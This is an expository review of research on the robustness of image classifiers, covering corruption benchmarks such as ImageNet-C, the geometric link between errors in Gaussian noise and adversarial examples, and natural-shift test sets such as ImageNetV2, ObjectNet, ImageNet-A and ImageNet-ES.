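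Flip probability measures consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer throughout a sequence scores zero, the best possible score. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P can also rank networks differently. VGG-19 had a worse mCE than ResNet-18 but changed its answers less often, with a mean flip rate of 66.9%. ImageNet-P shows, as ImageNet-C cannot, that answers can change even when an image has hardly moved from the training distribution.

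### People and networks on the same distorted images

Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark scores include no human results, although they called the supposedly superhuman classifiers "decidedly subhuman". In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared people with three networks (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) on 12 kinds of distortion, some natural, such as blur and rotation, and some purely artificial.

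The researchers took several steps to make the comparison between people and networks fair. Most people cannot tell apart the more than 100 dog breeds in ImageNet, so the task used 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. Because the networks process each image in a single pass, each image appeared for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited how long the brain could process it. Five or six people took part in most experiments, and together they completed 82,880 trials in a laboratory.

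People and networks did about equally well on images with colours removed or altered. People did slightly better on low-contrast images and much better on blurred, rotated and noisy ones. As the distortion grew stronger, the networks spread their answers less evenly over the 16 categories. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every image "bottle", while people still spread their answers fairly evenly.

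One possible explanation is that the networks had not been trained on such distortions, so Geirhos and colleagues trained new networks on distorted images. Each new network outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on, so the network design could handle the images. But the networks did not generalize well to other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look similar to a person, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance (6.25%) on the other. Even after training on eight distortions at once, accuracy on whichever type of noise the researchers left out was only 11–14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on that noise.

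Geirhos and colleagues argue that developers cannot train on every distortion, because the possibilities are unlimited. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, reply that the earlier experiments used far stronger noise than necessary. They added Gaussian noise to half of the training images in each batch and tuned its strength. With a well-chosen strength, ResNet-50 matched the best previous results on ImageNet-C, and noise training also helped with corruptions other than noise.

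The reply shows that training on one corruption can improve average accuracy on others, but accuracy on some of them can still fall. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) notes earlier results in which training with Gaussian noise made models less accurate in fog and at low contrast. A developer who looks only at the average could therefore make a car's camera system worse in the conditions where accuracy matters most.

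The comparison with people is limited by the age of the networks, which date from 2014 and 2015. People have also seen rain, snow and blur all their lives, so part of their advantage on natural distortions may come from experience. However, they still recognised objects under many artificial distortions they had not seen before. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) uses the human results to study how people's mistakes differ from those of networks.

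### Simulated and real weather

Simulated fog may miss much of what real fog does to a scene. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether performance on simulated corruptions predicts performance in real weather. They studied semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. They took models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, and tested them on Cityscapes images with the 15 simulated corruptions at the middle severity, and on ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

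They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across models. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

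Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, which is reasonable for a general comparison. But their further conclusion that researchers do not need to photograph real conditions goes too far, given their own results on fog and darkness. Squaring the correlation for fog gives 0.12, so scores in simulated fog account for only about 12% of the variation between models in real fog. Scores in simulated frost predicted scores in real fog better than scores in simulated fog did.

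A high correlation between simulated and real accuracy also doesn't establish how much accuracy models lose in real conditions. If every model lost 10 points in simulated snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation would be perfect, but the simulation would understate the loss by 20 points. ResNet-50's error of about 54% in ImageNet-C fog is therefore specific to the algorithm that generated the fog, and its error on a foggy road could be higher or lower.

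### Training that resembles the test

Data augmentation alters training images at random, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, so that a model learns to ignore such changes. Many of the early improvements on ImageNet-C came from new augmentation methods. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, suspected that these methods worked partly because their alterations happened to resemble the corruptions in the test.

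Training images can resemble the test corruptions even when developers follow the rule against training on those corruptions. One common method shifts copies of an image sideways and overlays them, which produces something much like motion blur without using a blurring algorithm. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, networks trained with such geometric changes handled motion blur much better than a standard network did, while colour changes did not help.

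To measure the resemblance, Mintun and colleagues pass images through a network before and after a transformation t and record the average change in the values of its last hidden layer, f(t). The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

d = min ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖,

where a ranges over a large sample of the transformations the method can produce, and f̄(c) is the average of f over random versions of the corruption. They use the minimum because a network can learn from rare examples, so a method needs to produce something similar to the corruption only occasionally. The researchers trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic image changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

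If resemblance explains the improvements, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the severities so that a standard ResNet-50 made about as many errors on these ten as on ImageNet-C. The table gives average error rates for that network and for four augmentation methods.

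| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, reduced the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 points on the new corruptions, so most of its benefit was specific to the benchmark. AugMix, which mixes many different image changes, kept about 60% of its improvement on the new corruptions, and combining it with DeepAugment kept about 55%. Five models that were robust for reasons other than augmentation did not consistently do worse on the new corruptions, so the new corruptions are probably not harder in general.

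These results partly support the objection. An improvement on ImageNet-C can overstate progress, sometimes greatly, but broad augmentation also helps against corruptions unlike those in the test. The new corruptions include checkerboard patterns and artificial sparkles, which few cameras will record, so the experiment does not measure how much of each improvement would carry over to ordinary use. Mintun and colleagues recommend that researchers hold back some types of corruption from development, just as they hold back test images. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes the wider problem of developers improving a metric at the expense of the quality it is meant to measure.

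### Adapting to a persistent corruption

ImageNet-C requires a model to treat each image separately, as if the model had never seen the corruption before. In practice, a snowstorm or a dirty lens affects many images in a row. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore argue that the benchmark underestimates what models could achieve in many applications.

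Their method uses batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales each internal feature by its mean and variance so that later layers receive values in the range they expect. After training, the network normally keeps using the means and variances of the training images. Snow changes the features, and the stored values no longer fit. Schneider and colleagues replace them with a mixture of old and new values. For the mean, this is

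μ = (N/(N + n)) · μ(training) + (n/(N + n)) · μ(new),

where n is the number of new images and N sets how much weight the training images keep. The variance has the same formula. The method requires neither labels nor retraining.

Adapting to a single corrupted image reduced ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 71.4%. Eight images brought it to 65.0%, and all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity brought it to 62.2%. With this full adaptation, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. Accuracy on clean images is 76.1%, so the method recovered slightly less than a third of the lost accuracy. All 25 networks that the researchers took from a standard software library also improved.

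The method works only when the images share a corruption. When Schneider and colleagues mixed images with different corruptions and severities, it barely reduced the error, from 61.1% to 60.9%. A car driving through a long snowstorm could therefore benefit, but a website that receives photographs from thousands of different phones probably could not. The method also failed to help networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The mCE of one such network fell only from 51.7% to 51.6%, and that of the largest rose from 45.7% to 47.3%.

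The same statistics can indicate how much accuracy a model has lost. Schneider and colleagues measured the distance between the stored values and those of the corrupted images, and found that error rose with this distance. Within a single type of corruption, a straight-line fit predicted accuracy to within about 1–2 points. When they fitted the line to one corruption and applied it to others in the same group, the predictions were off by about 5–15 points. A system could in principle use such an estimate to detect that its camera images had deteriorated, without labelled data. However, the researchers calculated each distance from all the images with the same corruption and severity, so the estimate describes a large collection and cannot identify which individual answers are wrong.

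## What do errors in random noise reveal about a classifier?

Benchmarks such as ImageNet-C report how often a classifier errs on corrupted images. When the corruption is random noise, the error rate also helps estimate how close a clean photograph is to an image the classifier mislabels. If a classifier recognises the dog in a photograph but mislabels some noisy copies of it, it often also mislabels an image almost identical to the original. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) calculates how close that image should be and tests the calculation on real networks.

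### The error set

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. These numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in 3,072-dimensional space. The distance between two images is then the straight-line distance between their points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate.

The error set E contains every point in this space that the classifier gets wrong. Ford and colleagues consider only altered versions of real photographs, and assume that the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged. They write p for the distribution of ordinary images, q for a distribution of corrupted ones, and d(x, E) for the distance from an image x to the nearest error. They then define

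corruption robustness = P(x ∉ E), with x drawn from q,

adversarial robustness = P(d(x, E) > ε), with x drawn from p.

Corruption robustness is the share of corrupted images that the classifier gets right. Adversarial robustness is the share of ordinary images with no error within a distance ε. Both depend on E, the set of images the classifier gets wrong, but corruption robustness depends on how much of the corrupted distribution lies in E, while adversarial robustness depends on how near E comes to ordinary images. In principle, a classifier could have a tiny region of errors within ε of every ordinary image, so that its corruption robustness was almost perfect and its adversarial robustness was zero.

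### Deriving the distance for a linear classifier

A linear classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary. Suppose it classifies a clean photograph x₀ correctly, and the boundary is a distance d from x₀. Every altered copy of x₀ that falls beyond the boundary is misclassified.

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to each coordinate, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It has no preferred direction, so its component along any single line also has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. This includes the shortest line from x₀ to the boundary. A noisy copy is wrong exactly when its component along that line exceeds d, which happens with probability

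μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

Ford and colleagues take a classifier with a 1% error rate in noise of σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23 from the clean image. Each of the n coordinates adds about σ² to the squared length of the noise, so a noisy copy is typically at a distance of σ√n, or 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. The classifier gets 99% of these copies right even though it makes an error at a point about 24 times closer.

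The gap arises because random noise spreads its length over thousands of directions, so almost none of it points towards the boundary, while an attacker can put the whole change in that direction. In three dimensions, noise has few directions to spread over, and at the same strength its length is only about 0.17, less than the distance to the error. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) showed that, for linear classifiers, robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to attack by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions.

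A change of length 0.23 is very hard to see. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, it alters each by about 0.004, or roughly one step on the usual 0–255 scale. Noise with σ = 0.1 alters a typical value by about 25 steps.

### How closely real networks match the prediction

The formula may not hold for neural networks, because their boundaries are curved. To test it, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of an image's noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error using projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes an image step by step in the direction that most increases the network's loss. For both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they tested networks with ordinary training and networks trained on noisy images. They also tested a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, meaning it was trained on attacked images.

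Most images lay close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated from it the most, with errors farther away than predicted. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as expected from the error rates in noise, so explaining them does not require a strangely shaped boundary.

One example is a photograph of a panda. With noise of typical length 31.4 added, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at only 0.024. PGD may miss the nearest error, which weakens the evidence that networks follow the formula exactly, but not the evidence that errors are nearby.

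Random noise is nonetheless a poor way to find these errors. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider a flat boundary at distance ε and random changes drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ. They prove that a change crosses the boundary with probability at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and changes up to ten times as long as the shortest attack, the bound is about one in ten million. This is compatible with the 1% error rate in the earlier example, because the noise there is 24 times as long as the distance to the error, which raises the bound to about 3%.

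Sutton and colleagues successfully attacked 94.2% of ImageNet validation images on a ResNet-50. They then tried 2,000 random changes to each of these images, up to ten times as large as the attack, and only 2.5% of the images were misclassified even once. In the same test on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, about 41% of the images were misclassified at least once, far more than a flat boundary would allow. Either the attack missed errors closer to the images, or those boundaries are not flat.

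### What the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality proves

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem, gives a related result for classifiers with boundaries of any shape. It resembles the fact that a disc has the shortest perimeter of all plane shapes with a given area, but it uses probability instead of area. Among all sets that contain a Gaussian sample with probability μ, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when the set expands by a distance ε in every direction.

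Let q be the distribution of noisy copies of x₀, and let μ be the classifier's error rate on them. The expanded error set contains every point within ε of an error, so the theorem says that

P(d(x, E) ≤ ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ), with x drawn from q.

Now let ε* be the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error. At ε*, the left side equals ½, so the expression inside Φ on the right cannot exceed 0. If μ is below ½, it follows that

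ε* ≤ −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

If μ is ½ or more, the median distance is 0. In the example with a 1% error rate and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.23 of an error. No network design or training method can avoid this without lowering the error rate in noise. Doubling the bound to 0.47 requires cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

The theorem applies to noisy copies of a photograph, so it doesn't show that the clean photograph, x₀, is close to an error. A classifier could be right everywhere within a distance of 5.71 from x₀ and wrong everywhere beyond it. About 1% of noisy copies would then fall outside this ball and be misclassified. The typical noisy copy would be only about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean photograph would be 5.71 away. The evidence that real networks also make errors close to clean photographs comes from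 experiments.

For five networks, Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image to the nearest error. This distance was already close to the theoretical maximum. Adversarial training moved errors farther away mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

Other theorems show that errors near clean inputs are unavoidable, but only for idealised distributions, such as points spread evenly over a sphere. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated the minimum error rate that this geometry imposes on benchmark image datasets. In most settings, the best robustly trained models had error rates under attack far above that minimum, so geometry of this kind cannot be the only cause of their errors. A shortage of training data may be another cause. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust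 Classification*, construct a problem in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn, while a robust classifier exists but requires an exponential amount of data to learn. They also find that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

### Training on noise

Training on noisy images is an obvious remedy if errors in noise imply errors nearby, but the resulting networks can generalize poorly to new noisy images. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15. It correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of test images with noise from the same distribution. With σ = 0.25, the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%. By comparison, an ordinary network correctly classifies about 95% of clean test images.

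The network had therefore learned to recognise its training photographs through the noise, but much of that ability did not carry over to new ones. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, because strong noise hides detail in a small image. The errors were also spread across many photographs. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000 across their noisy copies.

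The evidence on whether noise training protects against attacks is mixed. Ford and colleagues found that it improved robustness moderately on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but less than adversarial training did. Sutton and colleagues found that it did not significantly improve robustness on CIFAR-10 and greatly reduced accuracy. *Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024) points to later methods that turn robustness to added noise into a provable guarantee against attacks. Sutton and colleagues object that such methods can need exponentially many noisy samples per image.

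Noise is more clearly useful for checking claims about defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective. These defences made errors harder for an attack to find but did not remove them. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test could have exposed the problem earlier.

### Contrast, fog and compression

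The geometric argument applies to Gaussian noise, and its conclusions do not hold for every natural shift. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of ImageNet-C with smaller images, for three of Ford and colleagues' networks.

| Training | Benchmark average | Shot noise | Most severe contrast change | Most severe fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 85.7% | 76.6% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 55.3% | 44.2% |
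| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 19.4% | 38.0% |

Adversarial training and noise training both raised average accuracy by nearly five points and greatly improved accuracy in noise. But under severe contrast change, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 30 points and noise training lowered it by 66.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes et al., 2019) explains the trade-off through spatial frequency. High frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur, and low frequencies carry broad changes in light and dark. Compared with natural images, noise is concentrated in the high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect the low ones. Training on noise or adversarial attacks teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which fog disturbs.

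To test the explanation, the researchers added wave patterns of a single frequency to the images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest.

Frequency is only part of the explanation. In a further experiment, Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network's accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, when it should have risen if only frequency mattered. Real or simulated fog has a spatial structure that random noise lacks, even when the frequencies match.

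Ford and colleagues also found that file compression can undo much of the benefit of noise training. An ImageNet network trained on noise was 57% accurate on the most severe Gaussian noise when it received the noisy images directly, but 10% accurate on the published ImageNet-C files, which contain the same corruption saved as JPEGs. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions, but in one example the network's answer changed from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine", with 52%.

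Noise training raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% on the uncompressed images but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the JPEG files, averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise. The network had apparently adapted to the exact texture of computer-generated noise, which compression alters. Scores on ImageNet-C are therefore comparable only if researchers used the same version of the images.

### Are the two kinds of robustness independent?

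MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is a clear exception to the link between noise and attacks. An adversarially trained MNIST network resists small attacks but handles noise worse than an ordinary network. In Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, it is 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. When random pixels turn black, its accuracy is 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. The digits are almost purely black and white, so the network can learn to round each pixel to one or the other, which erases small changes. Its boundary is then far from flat, and the linear prediction fails.

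Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) conclude in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet photographs into five classes, such as birds and dogs, and tested them on ten common changes, including rotation and partly covered objects. For each change, they divided accuracy on the altered images by accuracy on clean ones. This ratio averaged 0.85 for the ordinary network and 0.84 or 0.85 for each of the four adversarially trained networks.

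The individual scores do not support independence, because they include gains and losses that cancel in the average. The table shows these scores for the ordinary network and for the one trained on PGD attacks.

| Change to the image | Ordinary training | Adversarial training (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
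| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Average of all ten changes | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Adversarial training had large effects in opposite directions, depending on the type of image change, and the pattern for noise, blur and contrast matches what Ford and colleagues found. A different mixture of changes would have raised or lowered the average.

Laugros and colleagues have better evidence in the other direction. A network trained on all ten common changes averaged 0.97 on them, but it scored between 0.01 and 0.08 under attacks designed with full knowledge of the network, about the same as the ordinary network. These attacks could alter each pixel value by up to 5% of its range, so they may have been too strong to reveal a modest gain. Still, a network can handle common image changes well and fail almost completely under attack.

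### Test errors and adversarial errors

The two kinds of error also tend to occur on different images. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied this with Squiggles, a set of computer-drawn curves that a network must sort by whether they cross themselves. A program computes each correct label, which avoids the disputed labels found in photograph collections. The program can also change a curve gradually until its correct label changes, and the size of the change needed is a measure of the curve's difficulty.

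After training on 66 million drawings, a network was 98.75% accurate. Its mistakes were mostly on hard cases. Of the drawings it misclassified, 53% were within the smallest measured distance of the true boundary between the classes, compared with 6% of all drawings. A person would also struggle to see the crossing in many of the misclassified drawings.

Adversarial errors showed no such pattern. A pixel change of length 0.15, which is very hard to notice, reduced accuracy to 12.86%, and the attack worked on easy drawings as well as hard ones. When the researchers instead attacked the curve itself, so that the result was still a valid drawing from the same source, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. They conclude that nearly all the successful pixel attacks produced images that looked the same as before but were outside the distribution of drawings.

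Training with noise restored accuracy under the pixel attack to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were on difficult drawings. The improvement was much larger than Ford and colleagues obtained on photographs. Kindermans and Staats expect noise training to become harder as images grow, because the space it has to cover around each image grows rapidly. When they doubled the width and height of the drawings and scaled the attack to match, accuracy with noise training was 88.52%.

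These findings are compatible with those of Ford and colleagues, who connect adversarial examples to errors on noisy images. A network can classify clean test images almost perfectly and still misclassify many images just outside their distribution.

### An inference for detection

Errors can lie very close to ordinary images, so a model can fail on an input that doesn't look unusual. This is an inference from the geometry, since none of these experiments tested an OOD detector for natural shifts. In the linear example, the error is 0.23 from a clean photograph, while the typical noisy copy is 5.54 away and the classifier gets 99% of such copies right. A detector that scored images by their pixel distance from familiar ones would rank the error as more ordinary than the noisy copies.

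Natural shifts are less dangerous than these distances suggest, because researchers found the nearest errors by deliberate search, and random changes of the same length would almost never reach them. In the JPEG test, an ordinary process also caused errors through a barely visible change, but the images already contained severe noise, which a detector might well have flagged.

Many detectors also score an image by the network's outputs or internal features, which can change sharply when the pixels hardly change. The attacked Squiggles were outside the distribution of drawings, so a detector with an exact model of that distribution could in principle have rejected them. Nobody has such a model for photographs. Kindermans and Staats note that attackers have defeated defences built on this idea, and attribute these failures to the difficulty of learning the distribution of natural images accurately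 enough.

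## Do models also fail on real photographs that nobody altered?

ImageNet-C's simulated fog makes a dog harder to see but leaves its pose, position and background as they were in the original ImageNet photograph. A photograph from a new source can differ in all of these at once, and nobody can list the differences precisely enough to imitate them with an algorithm. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) therefore separates test sets of unmodified images from those that alter existing ones.

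An unaltered photograph has no clean original to compare it with, so it is hard to tell why a model scores lower on a new collection. The images may be unlike its training data, but they may also be harder for anyone to recognise or have the wrong labels.

### ImageNetV2: repeating the original collection

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to make the shift as small as possible by collecting new test images in the same way as ImageNet's originals. They took candidates from Flickr, the photo-sharing site ImageNet had used, and chose images uploaded around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 candidates and picked the ones that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and its selection frequency is the share who picked it. For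 each class, the researchers drew ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images, and removed wrong labels by hand. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

Nearly all the tested models lost 11–14 percentage points of accuracy. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the most accurate model of the time from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, chance would usually move a score by no more than one point.

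One suspect was overfitting to the test set. Researchers had compared models on the same ImageNet images for almost a decade, and may have kept whatever happened to work on them. In that case, later models should have gained less on new images than on the old ones. They gained slightly more, following the line

new accuracy = 1.11 · original accuracy − 20.2 points.

The ranking of the models also barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that overfitting was unlikely to be the cause, although they could not exclude a form of it that lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount. They favored the explanation that the new images were slightly harder, and tested it by drawing two more test sets from the same candidate images with stricter selection rules.

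| Selection rule | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, yet the choice among them moved average accuracy by 14 points.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching itself was flawed. They compare it to sorting coins. Suppose one pile holds trick coins that always land heads and another holds fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and matches the trick coins with the fair coins that landed heads every time. About one fair coin in 1,000 passes, but on further flips it lands heads only half the time.

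Ten workers' judgments give a noisy measurement of an image's selection frequency. Most Flickr candidates were poor examples of their class, so when one received a high selection frequency, it was often by chance. ImageNet's images had already passed a strict selection, so their high frequencies were more often accurate. In a simplified version of the process, with n workers per image, a share n/(n + k) of the new test set follows the intended distribution and the rest follows the unfiltered Flickr distribution, where k depends on how widely selection frequencies vary. With ten workers and k = 4, 29% of the images would come from the unfiltered distribution.

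Engstrom and colleagues then showed images from both sets to 40 workers each. They measured an average selection frequency of 80.7% for the new images and 85.2% for the original ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 73% and 71%. The new images were therefore less obvious examples of their classes. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop remained. A different statistical method left 4.6 points. The corrected line has a slope of 1.01 ± 0.09, so later models no longer clearly gain more, or less, on the new images than on the original ones.

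Most of the original loss therefore shows how strongly models' accuracy depends on how people select the pictures, not that models fail on photographs equivalent to ImageNet's. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both sets, which suggests that the less obvious images are mainly a problem for models. Deployed models also have to handle unclear pictures, since no workers discard them first.

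### ObjectNet: unfamiliar viewpoints and backgrounds

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) deliberately made the shift large in *ObjectNet*. In ordinary datasets, chairs usually stand upright and bananas lie in kitchens, so a model can use these patterns to guess the object. ObjectNet breaks them by randomising the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. Mechanical Turk workers took the pictures with a mobile app, and the dataset has 50,000 images in 313 categories, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). Of these categories, 113 overlap with ImageNet's.

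The researchers released no training images with the test. TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) explains that the researchers wanted to avoid correlations between training and test data that large models can exploit but people cannot see. TechTalks adds that people generally have no trouble recognising the objects. Models scored 40–45 points lower on this test than on other benchmarks.

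An ObjectNet photograph often contains several objects but has only one label, so a model that correctly names the mug beside a labelled banana is counted as wrong. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, therefore drew boxes around the labelled objects and gave six networks only the contents of each box. Accuracy rose by about 20–30 points overall, and from 27% to 70% for bananas. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which tested a different family of models on the same boxes, also found a solid improvement.

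The size of the correction is uncertain. Borji's networks scored lower on whole images than Barbu and colleagues' networks did, which inflates the gain from cropping. His follow-up, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), reports a gain of only 10–15 points over the originally published scores. He calculates that even if cropping added 25 points to the best published result, accuracy would still be lower than on ImageNet.

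Cropping removes rival objects, but it also removes surroundings that help a model recognise the labelled one. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) tested recent models on tight crops of 96,051 objects in ImageNet photographs. Enlarging each crop as far as possible without touching another annotated object raised accuracy by about 10%. The same study found that in about 10% of cases, models fail on the largest object in a picture but recognise a smaller one, so single-label scores understate what models can recognise on ImageNet as well as on ObjectNet. Part of the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet therefore comes from the scoring, and the rest is a real loss on ordinary objects that people recognise easily.

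### ImageNet-A: photographs a classifier got wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected natural photographs on which models fail. Their test set, ImageNet-A, covers 200 ImageNet classes that a competent classifier should not confuse. They downloaded labelled pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They discarded a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same mistake could appear, and hand-picked clear pictures of a single subject. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after the networks' results were applied, 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated mistakes, and 80 entered the test set. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images. A companion set, ImageNet-O, contains unfamiliar classes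 and tests out-of-distribution detectors.

Ordinary classifiers correctly label at least 90% of ImageNet's own photographs of these classes. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2%, while the researchers estimate that people score about 90%.

The filter largely guarantees the 2.2% accuracy. It removed 89% of the dragonfly pictures. That figure is not an accuracy rate, because one correct crop was enough to remove a picture, but ResNet-50 clearly handled most of the dragonfly pictures that people upload. A developer therefore cannot use ImageNet-A to estimate how often a camera will record a picture that the model gets wrong.

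Networks that were not used in the filtering provide better evidence. DenseNet-121 scored about 2% and ResNet-152 scored 6.1%. DeiT-base, a vision transformer, has a quite different design and reached 28.2%. These networks also misclassified most of the photographs chosen to make another network fail, which suggests that the networks had learned similar shortcuts. Hendrycks and colleagues found models that associated snow with shovels and wood with nails. A classifier's labels for successive pictures of one swimming alligator included cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

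But the difficulty was partly specific to one generation of models. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate networks, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. On test sets that researchers collected without a filter, models initially lost less accuracy, but progress was much slower.

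### ImageNet-ES: real light and camera settings

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) returned to photographs with known labels, but changed the physical conditions instead of the image file. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a room with no outside light and photographed the screen about 202,000 times, with the room lights on or off and with different settings for ISO (the camera's sensitivity to light), shutter speed and aperture. Every shot has the same label as its original, which largely removes the doubts about selection and labelling that affect the other test sets.

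The table gives accuracy on shots of the 1,000 photographs in the test half of the collection.

| Network | Original photographs | Automatic exposure | Average of all manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 87.6% | 41.1% | 54.3% | 83.3% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3% | 62.0% | 66.2% | 86.8% |
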